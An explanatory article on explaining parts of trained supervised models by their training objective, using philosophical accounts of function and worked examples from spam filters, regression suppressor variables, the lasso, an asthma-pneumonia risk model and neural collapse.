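# Explaining the parts of a trained supervised model by its training objective

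## What it means to explain part of a model by its training objective

A machine-learning model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers set automatically by a training procedure. After training, researchers can ask why the model has a particular component, such as a weight, an artificial neuron, or a property of the input that the network has come to encode. They can answer by describing how the component works inside the model, or by describing how it helps to lower the training objective, the quantity that training is designed to minimise. Biologists give the second kind of explanation when they say that animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Applying it to models takes some care, because philosophers disagree about what such an explanation means even for hearts.

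### Supervised training

In supervised learning, developers start from examples whose correct answers they already have. Each example pairs an input x with a target y: a photograph with the name of the animal in it, say, or an email with the label "spam" or "not spam". The developers choose a family of models, meaning a formula or network design with its parameters left open, and a loss, a number that measures how far a model's predictions are from the targets. Often they add a penalty, a term that grows with some property of the parameters, such as their size. (A penalty on squared size goes by the name of weight decay.) Training then searches the family for parameters θ that make the total small:

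J(θ) = average over the examples of L(F(x; θ), y) + λR(θ)

Here J is the training objective, F(x; θ) is the model's prediction, L is the loss on one example, R is the penalty, and λ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose that 100 of a spam filter's training emails contain the word "free" and that 80 of those are spam. The filter has a single parameter, a weight w for that word, and gives each of these emails the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)) of being spam. Its loss on an email is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. With w = 0, each email gets a probability of 0.5, and the average loss is 0.69. With w = 1.39, each email gets a probability of 0.8, which matches the actual share of spam, and the average loss falls to its minimum of 0.50.

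Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, finds this value by repeatedly computing the slope of the objective at the current w and moving w a little way downhill. At w = 0 the slope is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so w increases. With a step size of 1, the first step takes w to 0.3 and the second to about 0.53, and the steps shrink as w approaches 1.39, where the slope is zero. If the developers add a penalty of 0.1w², the minimum of J moves to about w = 0.68, because beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the loss falls.

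Developers usually hold back part of their data as a test set (Räz 2024, *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*) and use it to check whether the model also predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on. The objective J includes only the training data. A component can therefore lower J without improving predictions on new emails, or even while making them worse.

Large language models learn by predicting the next word of a text, or a word that the developers have masked. As in classical supervised learning, each prediction has a known target, the word that actually appeared in the text, and a loss measures how far the prediction was from it. Räz distinguishes this "self-supervised" training from classical supervised learning, and it does differ in that nobody has to label the text, but the difference hardly matters for explaining a model's components.

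### Why this rather than that

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), he gives such a question three parts: the topic, which is the fact to be explained; the contrast-class, which is the set of alternatives the questioner has in mind; and the relevance relation, which determines what sort of reason would count as an answer. If the question is why Adam ate the apple rather than the pear, the answer is that Eve offered him an apple, but if the question is why he ate it rather than refusing it, the answer has to give his motives. The relevance relation can also change while the topic stays the same. One answer to why blood circulates is that the heart pumps it through the arteries, and another is that it circulates to bring oxygen to the tissues.

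The question of why a weight has a particular value is ambiguous unless it specifies an alternative value. The spam filter's weight for "free" is 1.39 rather than 0 because the word appears mostly in spam. It is 1.39 rather than 3 because one in five emails with the word is legitimate, and a weight of 3 would give every email with the word a 95 per cent probability of being spam, which would raise the loss to 0.65. It is 1.39 rather than 0.68 because the developers left out the penalty. All three explanations are true, but they depend on different parts of the training set-up.

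Räz argues that contrasts in machine learning should range over models and data in this way, and not only over inputs. He also denies that every explanation is contrastive. Someone may want a full account of a simple predictor and get one, and a narrow contrast can exclude what needs explaining, such as the choice of model. That seems right in general, but an explanation by the training objective needs a stated alternative, because "it lowers the objective" has no definite meaning until we say what the comparison is with.

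Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limit on the relevance relation, so that given a suitable relation of "astral influence", the positions of the stars would explain the hour of a person's death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* replies on van Fraassen's behalf that accepted science rules such relations out, but adds that van Fraassen's account then gives little guidance when scientists disagree about whether a true theory explains anything. The objection also matters for trained models. Almost any useful component can be said to lower the training loss, but saying so does not by itself explain anything. An explanation must also connect the lower loss with the presence of the component.

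### What a heart is for

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Physiologists count the pumping as its function and the noise as a side effect, and philosophers have explained the difference in more than one way.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, defines a part's function relative to an analysis of what the whole system can do. For example, we can explain the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen and waste round the body by breaking it down into simpler capacities of the parts, suitably organised, much as we explain a factory's output by the tasks along its assembly line. On this definition, a part has the function of doing something in the system if and only if it can do it and the analysis adequately accounts for the system's capacity partly by appeal to that ability. This function is the part's causal role, and it does not depend on the part's history.

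The definition is very broad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* reports the standard counterexamples, including a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Cummins accepts that functions are relative to the capacity one is studying. He adds that an analysis has little interest unless the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in type, so that the way the parts are organised explains some of the whole's capacity. He admits that this is a matter of degree.

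Cummins mainly attacked the assumption that a function explains why a part is present. Carl Hempel had already pointed out that one cannot deduce that an animal has a heart from the fact that its blood circulates, because an artificial pump would do as well. Ernest Nagel tried to make the deduction valid by treating the part as necessary for the activity. Cummins replied that a part can have a function without being necessary. The function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, although in normal circumstances the right one could manage alone. His deeper objection was that what a heart does in an animal is not among the causes of the heart's being there, so it cannot explain why the heart is there. He made an exception for artefacts. The upright of a sundial is there because it casts a shadow, but only in the sense that somebody put it there believing that it would.

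Larry Wright took the other side in his 1973 article "Functions", arguing that a thing's function is, roughly, the effect that explains why the thing is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993) credits Wright with changing the direction of the whole debate and regards much of the later literature as a refinement of his idea. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea in terms of natural selection. In the standard formulation, as Buller gives it, a trait has the function of producing an effect if and only if, at some point in evolutionary history, there was selection for the trait over alternatives because it had produced that effect. Philosophers call such an effect a selected effect. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood and not to make a thumping sound, since no ancestor left more offspring because its heart was audible.

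This also gives a reply to Cummins' causal complaint. The pumping of earlier hearts helped a living dog's ancestors survive and leave descendants with hearts, even though the dog's own heart did not cause itself to exist. In *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, McClamrock argues more generally, against Cummins, that functions can figure in a causal explanation of why a structure is present, in both evolved organisms and artefacts.

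Biologists also use optimality models. They list the designs or behaviours open to an organism, state the constraints, choose a measure of success and work out which option does best. David Lack explained the number of eggs in a bird's nest this way. A larger brood leaves less food for each chick, so some intermediate number of eggs yields the most surviving young. The calculation shows that this number is advantageous, but it is a separate hypothesis that selection has led birds to lay that many eggs because of the advantage. Field studies have often found clutches smaller than the calculated best, so biologists looked for disadvantages of larger clutches that the simple model had left out.

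An explanation by the training objective closely resembles an optimality model, with J as the measure of success and the model family among the constraints. It also relies on the model's training history, because gradient descent changes parameters according to their effect on J. Philosophers can dispute whether this history is enough to give a component a function in the strict sense.

### How a part works

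A mechanistic explanation identifies the parts of a system, what they do, and how their arrangement in space and time lets them produce the behaviour of the whole. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes two kinds of question that such explanations can answer. The first is about the causes that produced a capacity, as in "How do children develop the capacity for episodic recall?", and the second is about how the capacity works within the system that has it, as in "How do human beings encode episodic memories?" Researchers who study the mechanisms of neural networks usually ask the second kind. They want to know which components respond to which parts of the input, what those components compute, and how later stages use the result.

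Cummins calls a part's causal role its "function", but identifying such roles still belongs with this inward-looking work. Suppose an analysis of how a network recognises cats assigns one neuron the role of detecting whiskers. This explains how the network recognises cats, but not why training produced a whisker detector rather than something else.

Biologists made a similar distinction decades ago. In 1961, Ernst Mayr separated proximate from ultimate causes, using the example of a warbler that left New Hampshire one night in late August. The proximate causes were the shortening days and a mass of cold air, which triggered its departure. The ultimate causes were that the bird eats insects and would starve in a northern winter, and that selection over many generations has given its species a disposition to leave. Two years later, Niko Tinbergen asked four questions about any behaviour: what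 mechanism controls it, how it develops in the individual, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved. For a trained model, the question about mechanism stays the same, and the question about survival becomes one about the objective. Development and evolution are harder to separate, because a training run is the development of one individual model and often also the only process resembling selection that its parameters have gone through.

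### The comparison claim and the attainment claim

These distinctions supply the pieces for a general form of explanation, although none of the philosophers above puts it in these words:

*A component has property P rather than Q because P gives a lower objective than Q on these data within this family of models, and because training reaches solutions with that advantage.*

The comparison claim is the premise that P gives a lower value of J than Q would. The attainment claim is the premise that training reaches solutions with that advantage. Both are true of the one-word spam filter. A weight of 1.39 gives a loss of 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a weight of 0. The objective has a single minimum, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to it from any starting point.

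Small changes to the filter can make either claim false. Suppose "free" and "winner" always appear in the same emails, and the filter has a weight for each word. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. A filter with 1.39 on "free" and 0 on "winner" has the same loss as one with the weights swapped, so the comparison claim is false. Something outside the objective, perhaps the initial weights, explains which arrangement the filter has. If the developers add a penalty on the squared weights, splitting the sum evenly gives a lower J than any uneven split.

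The two-word filter also shows that one has to specify what happens to the rest of the model under Q. Setting the weight on "free" to 0 and changing nothing else raises the loss from 0.50 to 0.69. If the weight on "winner" can then readjust, the loss returns to 0.50. Switching off a component in a trained model is a different comparison from training a new model without it, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the component matters.

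In the single-word example, the attainment claim fails if a developer copied the weight of 1.39 from last year's filter and locked it before training. The comparison claim is still true, because 1.39 gives a lower loss than 0. But the weight would have been 1.39 even if the word had appeared equally often in spam and in ordinary mail, so the lower loss doesn't explain why the weight is 1.39. More commonly, the attainment claim fails because training stops too soon. After one step w is 0.3, and someone reasoning from the objective alone would have wrongly predicted 1.39.

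One can test the comparison claim by calculating J with P and with Q. To test the attainment claim, one can retrain the model from other starting points, or on data changed so that P loses its advantage, and see whether P goes away.

The attainment claim needs more support in a neural network than in a spam filter with one weight. A network's objective typically has many valleys, and gradient descent follows only the local slope, so nothing guarantees that it ends in the deepest one. Training often gets close to the lowest possible value anyway, and Räz lists why as an open problem in the field. Mathematicians have shown that, for some data and designs, training very simple networks (linear ones with a single hidden layer) does not get stuck. Räz reads these results as showing only how good solutions are possible, since nobody yet knows how far the same reasons apply to deep, non-linear networks.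 The attainment claim requires only that training reliably reach solutions in which P has its advantage over Q, even if they don't achieve the lowest possible value.

Naming Q also largely answers Hempel's point about artificial pumps, because we don't have to show that P was the only way to reach a low objective. If a third arrangement would have done equally well, the explanation of why the model has P rather than Q still stands. Why it has P rather than the third arrangement needs another explanation, or may be an accident of the starting values.

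### Where these explanations belong

Räz sorts explanations in machine learning by what they explain and what they explain it with. Each can come from any of five sources: the system in the world (S), the dataset sampled from it (D), the function from inputs to outputs (F), the model that computes this function (M), and the optimisation procedure (O). Many popular tools use the trained model to explain a single output. A saliency map, for instance, marks the parts of a picture that influenced the model's output.

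An explanation by the training objective explains a component of M using D, the model family and O. Räz doesn't give the loss its own letter, but introduces it as the measure of how closely F approximates D. The comparison claim therefore depends on the data, the model family and the loss, and the attainment claim also depends on O. Neither claim explains why the data are as they are. For example, studying J won't explain why spammers like to use the word "free", because that is a question about S.

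An inward-looking mechanistic explanation goes from M to F, or to a single output, and leaves out O. Räz calls explanations that don't mention O "post-optimization", and points out that they are the only kind available when a model's structure is open to inspection but its training is unknown. For example, someone who downloads a model's weights without its data or training set-up can trace its mechanisms, but can only conjecture why training produced them. The neuroscientists Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording suggest that the objective, the architecture and the learning rule may offer a more compact understanding of a network than any account of its finished weights.

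### Other meanings of "functional"

Philosophers of machine learning also use "functional" in senses that have little to do with training. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, defines functional interpretability as understanding the mathematical function that a trained model computes, meaning which output it gives for every input. He sets aside how training produced the model, and considers its inner workings only as far as they help us understand that function. Someone could understand the spam filter in this sense, knowing exactly how its classification changes with each word, without knowing why its weights have the values they do.

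Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, takes the term "functional understanding" from the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Daniel Wilkenfeld, who say it "relies on an appreciation for functions, goals, and purpose". For example, a mechanistic explanation of why an alarm clock beeps is that a circuit has closed, while a functional explanation is that its owner set it to wake her. This is similar to explaining the heart by its pumping. For opaque models, however, Páez applies the term to the purpose of the whole model and to the relation between its input features and its decisions. His examples are techniques that vary the input and observe the output, and they involve neither the model's components nor its training objective.

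Páez thinks that aiming for this kind of understanding partly gives up on explaining why a model does what it does. That is a fair objection to methods that don't look inside the model, but not to explaining a particular component by a stated comparison. Páez also reports a psychological finding that is a bigger problem for such explanations. People often favour functional over mechanistic reasoning and seem to find it less demanding, so an account of what a neuron is for can sound convincing before anyone has calculated the objective without that neuron.

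## Why does a regression coefficient have the value it has?

In linear regression, one can calculate the objective with and without a component using pencil and paper. A linear model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

A linear regression might predict a flat's price from its floor area and number of rooms. Its mechanism is fully visible. Räz counts linear models among the most interpretable in machine learning, partly because each coefficient is the strength with which its input enters the sum, and partly because a given change in an input always changes the output by the same amount. But someone who understands all this may still not know why the coefficient for rooms is negative rather than positive. Räz mentions the complaint that coefficients depend heavily on which inputs the developers selected, but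 sets it aside as a problem about what we can learn from a model about the world. This dependence is also a fact about the model, because the choice of inputs helps determine every coefficient's value.

### The least-squares condition

The usual objective is the average squared error. Write r = y − ŷ for the residual, the part of the target that the model gets wrong on one example. Now add a small amount ε to one coefficient, wⱼ, and leave the others alone. Each residual changes by −εxⱼ, and the objective becomes

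J = average of r² − 2ε × (average of r·xⱼ) + ε² × (average of xⱼ²)

If the average of r·xⱼ is not zero, a small ε of the same sign lowers J. No change can lower J at its minimum, so the average of r·xⱼ must be zero there for every input. The same argument applied to b shows that the residuals average to zero. Together, these conditions mean that the residual is uncorrelated with every input. Because J is convex, any coefficients that meet these conditions minimise J.

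With a single input, the condition gives w = Cov(x, y)/Var(x). Here Var is the variance, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and zero when they are uncorrelated. With two inputs, it gives two equations:

Var(x₁)·w₁ + Cov(x₁, x₂)·w₂ = Cov(x₁, y)

Cov(x₁, x₂)·w₁ + Var(x₂)·w₂ = Cov(x₂, y)

Both coefficients appear in both equations, so unless the inputs are uncorrelated, one cannot work out either coefficient separately.

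There is still a way to say what each coefficient depends on. Take one input, xⱼ, predict it as well as possible from the other inputs with a linear model, and keep only the part that this prediction misses. Call the leftover part x̃ⱼ. Then

wⱼ = Cov(x̃ⱼ, y)/Var(x̃ⱼ)

This follows because x̃ⱼ is uncorrelated with the other inputs and with the residual, so it covaries with only one term of the model, wⱼxⱼ. For the flats, the leftover part of "number of rooms" is how many more rooms a flat has than is usual for its size. Flats with more rooms generally cost more, so a model with rooms as its only input would have a positive coefficient. If buyers dislike cramped rooms, adding floor area to the model can make the coefficient for rooms negative, even though the flats and their prices haven't changed.

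We can also use the condition to calculate exactly how much the objective would rise without a given coefficient. If the inputs have mean zero, setting wⱼ to zero and keeping the rest of the model fixed raises the average squared error by wⱼ² × Var(xⱼ). If the other coefficients can readjust, the rise is only wⱼ² × Var(x̃ⱼ). The attainment claim needs little argument here because the objective has a single minimum, unless one input is an exact combination of the others, and standard software solves the equations directly.

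### Suppressor variables

An input can have a large coefficient even though it is uncorrelated with the target. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with brain recordings. One channel picks up a signal of interest, s, mixed with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = s + d. A second channel picks up only the disturbance, so x₂ = d. The model has to recover s.

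Suppose s and d are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Then x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The covariance with the target is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. The two equations become 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 0, so w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1. The model computes (s + d) − d = s and makes no errors.

The leftover formula explains the −1. The best prediction of x₂ from x₁ is x₁/2, which leaves x̃₂ = d − (s + d)/2 = (d − s)/2. This leftover part has a covariance of −0.5 with the target and a variance of 0.5, so the coefficient is −0.5/0.5 = −1. Although x₂ is uncorrelated with s, the part of x₂ that x₁ does not predict is strongly correlated with it.

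The coefficient on x₂ is −1 rather than 0 because the average squared error would be higher without x₂, whether or not w₁ is refitted. With x₁ alone, the best w₁ is 0.5, and the error rises from 0 to 0.5. Disconnecting x₂ from the trained model and leaving w₁ at 1 raises the error to 1, which is no better than predicting zero every time.

An input like x₂, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, can even have the largest coefficient in the model. In a second example by Haufe and colleagues, two classes of brain recording differ only in the first channel, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The first channel alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the class label, and the second has 0.04. The best linear combination of the two has a correlation of 0.92 and gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. A surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut might remove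 the wrong tissue. In the heartbeat example, two non-zero weights show only that at least one of the channels contains the signal.

Suppressors probably occur in many medical datasets. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) describes a disease that is equally common in men and women but has a physiological marker whose normal level differs between them. A good model uses the patient's sex to subtract the marker's normal level. A doctor who sees the large coefficient for sex could wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease.

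This matters for anyone who checks models for discrimination. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that a model's weight on a protected attribute may serve to remove that attribute's influence from the output. In the heartbeat example, the full model outputs s, which is independent of x₂ even though x₂ has a coefficient of −1. The best model without x₂ outputs (s + d)/2, which rises and falls with the heartbeat. Similarly, deleting sex from the medical model could make its predictions depend on sex when they hadn't before.

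### Suppressors and importance scores

Many researchers try to explain models with attribution methods, which score each input's importance. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived algebraically how the popular methods score a suppressor. They applied each method to the best possible linear classifier for a problem with two inputs and correlated noise, in which only the first input carries information about the class.

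Most methods gave the suppressor a non-zero score. These included the model's gradient, which for a linear model is its coefficients; LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case; SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs by averaging over combinations of them; and permutation importance, which shuffles one input's values across the examples and measures how much worse the predictions get. In the heartbeat example, shuffling x₂ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, because the model then subtracts another example's heartbeat instead of the one that is present.

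A few methods gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One is the Pattern method, which Haufe and colleagues had proposed for brain recordings. It replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the input and the model's output. In the heartbeat model, this covariance is 1 for the other input and 0 for the suppressor. All of these methods use statistics of the training data, but using such statistics doesn't guarantee a score of zero, since a version of SHAP that accounts for correlations still gave the suppressor a nonzero score.

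Wilming and colleagues had found the same in an earlier benchmark on simulated data. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 small images each, trained linear classifiers on them, and checked how well each method picked out the pixels that really differed between the classes. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Pattern came close to 1, while LIME and the permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6 even when the classifiers were almost always right.

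Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen's *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extended the correction to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, fits a linear approximation to the model near one case, then estimates how each input varies with the approximation's output. On artificial images containing geometric shapes, it generally outperformed the other attribution methods. The results were mixed when the shapes moved and rotated against correlated noise. Simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model, did as well as PatternLocal or better on those images, probably because the shapes had sharp edges.

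Whether the other methods are wrong about suppressors depends on the question being asked. The Berlin researchers require that an input count as important only if it has a statistical association with the target. That requirement is sensible for someone looking for a diseased brain region, but wrong for someone asking why a coefficient isn't zero, because removing the suppressor raises the loss. Permutation importance correctly measures this increase. It is a mistake, though, to infer from the increase that the suppressor carries information about the target by itself.

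The coefficients alone cannot show which kind of input one is looking at, so one also needs the training data. Haufe and colleagues note that the same weights would have a completely different interpretation if the inputs were independent. Weights of 1 and −1 might then combine two separate pieces of information about the target, with nothing to cancel, even though the model's arithmetic would be identical.

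### Why some coefficients are exactly zero

Linear regression has two common penalties. Ridge regression charges for the squares of the coefficients, and the lasso charges for their absolute values. Leaving out the intercept b and summing over the training examples, the two objectives are

Lasso: ½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ(|w₁| + … + |wₚ|)

Ridge: ½ Σ(y − ŷ)² + ½λ(w₁² + … + wₚ²)

The lasso typically sets some coefficients to exactly zero, while ridge only makes them smaller. The reason is easiest to see when the inputs are orthonormal, meaning that each input's squared values add up to 1 over the examples, and the products of any two different inputs add up to 0. The best value of each coefficient then doesn't depend on the others. Let z be the sum over the examples of an input times the target. Apart from a constant, that input's coefficient w contributes ½w² − zw to the squared-error term. Without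 a penalty, the best value is w = z.

Suppose that λ = 1 and that two inputs have z = 0.8 and z = 3. For the first input, moving w up from zero initially improves the fit at a rate of 0.8 per unit, but the lasso charges 1 per unit from the start. Moving w below zero makes the fit worse and costs just as much. The best value is therefore exactly 0. For the second input, the fit improves at a rate of 3 − w, which exceeds the charge until w = 2, and the coefficient stops there. The general rule, known as soft thresholding, is to move z towards zero by λ and to stop at zero if it gets there:

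w = sign(z) × max(|z| − λ, 0)

The ridge penalty is almost zero for a very small coefficient, so moving w slightly from zero toward z always lowers the objective if z isn't zero. The ridge solution is w = z/(1 + λ), which gives 0.4 and 1.5 for the two inputs. For the first input, moving w from 0 to 0.4 lowers the squared-error term by 0.24. The lasso penalty adds 0.4, so its objective rises by 0.16, whereas the ridge penalty adds 0.08, so its objective falls by 0.16.

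The lasso can give a coefficient of zero to an input that is related to the target. The first input has a positive product with the target and would get a coefficient of 0.8 without the penalty. Its coefficient is 0 because the developers chose to penalize the absolute size of coefficients and set the penalty higher than what the input could contribute to the fit.

A non-zero coefficient also doesn't mean that the input is informative by itself. Haufe and colleagues warn that a sparse model, one with few non-zero coefficients, can still include suppressors. In the heartbeat example, if the loss is half the average squared error plus a lasso penalty with λ = 0.1, the best coefficients are 0.8 and −0.7. The suppressor drops out only when λ reaches one third.

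The attainment claim needs more care for the lasso than for ordinary least squares. The absolute value has a kink at zero, and plain gradient descent with a fixed step size tends to jump back and forth across it, so a coefficient that should be zero ends up only close to zero. Algorithms designed for the lasso reach exactly zero because they include a soft thresholding step. The objective therefore explains why zero is the best value, but the coefficient is exactly zero partly because of the training algorithm.

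### Duplicated inputs

In the spam filter, the words "free" and "winner" always appeared together, so only the sum of their weights mattered. The same is true in linear regression when two inputs are identical. The conditions for their two coefficients are then the same equation, which determines only w₁ + w₂. If the best sum is 2, the model predicts equally well with coefficients of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 10 and −8.

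The loss explains why the sum of the coefficients is 2 rather than 3, but not why w₁ is 1 rather than 2. If gradient descent trained the model, the split depends on the starting point, because each step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0 and 0, they end at 1 and 1. If they start at 1 and 0, they end at 1.5 and 0.5. If they start at 9 and −9, they end at 10 and −8, and nothing in the data explains why the second coefficient is negative.

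A ridge penalty favours an even split, as it did in the spam filter, but the lasso penalty doesn't, because it is the same for coefficients of 1 and 1 as for 2 and 0. Explaining an even split by the penalty therefore requires specifying which one.

The split can also depend on something as arbitrary as units. Suppose a model has a person's height in metres as one input and in centimetres as another. A coefficient on centimetres has a hundred times the effect of an equal coefficient on metres, so it is a much cheaper way to get the same predictions under either penalty. The lasso uses only the centimetres, and ridge relies on them almost entirely. The objective fully explains why the model prefers centimetres, but the explanation has nothing to do with which input is more informative. Statisticians usually rescale inputs to a common variance before applying a penalty, which turns the two heights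 back into exact copies. (Neural networks have other sources of equally good solutions.)

### Asthma and pneumonia

An explanation by the objective can be correct and still leave out what a user most needs to know. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One system learned a rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. A logistic regression, which is a linear model for probabilities, like the spam filter, also learned a negative weight for asthma.

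Logistic regression has a condition much like that of least squares. At the minimum of the loss, without a penalty, the difference between the actual outcome and the predicted probability is uncorrelated with every input. For a yes-or-no input such as asthma, this means that the predicted number of deaths among asthmatic patients must equal the actual number. If a model without the asthma input predicts 110 deaths among 1,000 asthmatic patients but only 60 died, adding the input with a negative weight lowers both the predictions and the loss. A positive weight would make the predictions worse.

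The lower loss explains why the weight is negative rather than zero or positive, but not why fewer asthmatics died. Caruana and colleagues report that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that their risk fell below that of other patients. Without hospital treatment, they would have been at much higher risk. The negative weight lowers the loss because the training data reflect the care these patients received.

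The same pattern appeared in a more flexible model, which Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352. This model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Two quite different families of model gave asthma a negative effect, which is good evidence that the sign comes from the data and not from the form of the model. The flexible model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care, but they only suggest investigating this. The training objective explains the effects of all three inputs equally well, but the historical explanation is well supported only for asthma.

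Retraining the model on patients whose care did not depend on whether they had asthma would show whether the sign changes. But Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change or randomise patients' care just to collect better training data. The Pattern correction wouldn't reveal the problem, because asthma was associated with survival in the data and so isn't a suppressor here. It is dangerous to use that association to decide who gets the treatment that produced it.

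Whether the negative weight is a defect depends on what the model is used for. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) describes a pneumonia model of this kind as good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Doctors can easily repair the logistic regression by changing the weight for asthma to zero or a positive number. This raises the training loss, and the doctors' judgement then explains the weight. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is less reliable, because the other coefficients readjust. If asthmatic patients are also more likely to wheeze, the coefficient for wheezing could become more negative and bring back part of the error.

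## Why does a classifier space its classes evenly in the last layer?

Developers picked the inputs to the linear models above. A neural network that classifies images also ends in a linear model, but training determines that model's inputs as well as its coefficients. The earlier layers turn each image into a list of numbers, its feature vector h, often with several hundred entries. For each class k, the last layer has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ, and computes the score wₖ·h + bₖ. The network outputs the class with the highest score.

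This mechanism allows any arrangement of the classes in which each image's own class gets the highest score. In many trained networks, however, every class lies at almost the same angle from every other. Cats end up about as close to trucks as to dogs, even though they look more like dogs.

### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three network designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to the thousand categories of ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of training images. They trained 480 networks in all, using many step sizes, and continued long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. The loss can still fall in this "terminal phase" because it depends on how much probability the correct class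 gets, not only on whether that class ranks first.

As training continued, four regularities became steadily sharper. Papyan and colleagues call them neural collapse:

1. The feature vectors of all the training images in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
2. The class means, measured from their common centre, come to have equal lengths and equal angles between them, and the angle is the largest that all pairs can have at once.
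3. Each class's weight vector comes to point the same way as its class mean.
4. The network comes to give each image the class whose mean is nearest to the image's feature vector.

For the first regularity, they compared the spread of feature vectors within classes with the spread between classes. For the second, they computed the cosine of the angle between each pair of class means, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. For the fourth, they counted the test images to which the network and the nearest-mean rule assigned different classes.

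The last two regularities follow from the others. Papyan and colleagues proved that if the feature vectors have fully collapsed and the class means are evenly spaced, the best linear classifier has weight vectors along the class means and classifies by the nearest-mean rule. We still have to explain why the images of a class come together and why the classes spread out evenly.

### The largest equal angle

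Take K vectors of length 1, and suppose that the cosine between every pair is c. The squared length of their sum contains K terms equal to 1 and K(K − 1) terms equal to c:

|u₁ + u₂ + … + u_K|² = K + K(K − 1)c

A squared length cannot be negative, so c cannot be below −1/(K − 1). For three classes the limit is −1/2, which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees. For ten classes it is −1/9, or about 96.4 degrees, and for a thousand classes the angle is barely more than 90 degrees.

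If the angles differ, the same calculation limits how low the average cosine can be. Once the vectors reach that limit, moving one pair further apart must bring another pair closer together. Mathematicians call the evenly spaced arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame.

### Why even spacing lowers the objective

The networks' loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the correct label's probability. This is the spam filter's loss extended to any number of classes. With scores z₁, …, z_K for the K classes, the probability of class k is e^(zₖ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all the classes.

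In a real network, the feature vectors depend on millions of parameters in a complicated way. Several groups of researchers have therefore studied a free-feature model, which leaves out the earlier layers and treats the feature vector of each training image as something that training can set directly. Apart from a penalty on the constants b, its objective is

J = average cross-entropy + ½λ_W × (sum of squared weights) + ½λ_H × (sum of squared feature entries)

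In this model, minimizing J gives all the images of a class the same feature vector. For fixed weights, cross-entropy is a convex function of the feature vector, so its value at the mean of a class's feature vectors is no higher than its average over them. The penalty on squared feature entries is strictly lower at the mean unless the vectors are already equal. If the feature vectors of a class differ, moving them all to their mean therefore lowers J.

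For the spacing, suppose that each class's weight vector and feature vector point the same way, which gives the highest correct score for their lengths. Let s be the product of the two lengths, and let every pair of classes have cosine c. The correct class then scores s and every other class scores sc, so the loss is

log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−s(1 − c)))

Lowering c lowers the loss without changing any lengths, so the penalties stay the same. With three classes and s = 3, the loss is 0.095 if the classes are at right angles and 0.022 if they are 120 degrees apart. If the angles are 90, 135 and 135 degrees, the average loss is 0.040, because the loss rises more for the two classes that are close together than it falls for the third.

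This calculation assumes equal lengths and matching directions. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves the result without those assumptions. If the classes are equally large and feature vectors have at least as many entries as there are classes, every global minimum of J has identical feature vectors within each class, weight vectors proportional to them, and even spacing between classes. Only the overall rotation is arbitrary. In the free-feature model, any uneven arrangement therefore has a higher J than the best even one.

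Zhu and colleagues also supported the attainment claim. They proved that if feature vectors have more entries than there are classes, J has no local minima except the global ones. At every other point where the slope is zero, some direction leads downhill, and gradient descent from a random start almost surely escapes. They conjectured that this also holds when the number of entries equals the number of classes, and *Geometric Analysis of Unconstrained Feature Models with d=K* (2024) takes up that case. Zhu and colleagues then trained real networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using three quite different training algorithms. Collapse occurred with all three, so it isn't peculiar to one algorithm.

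### What free features leave out

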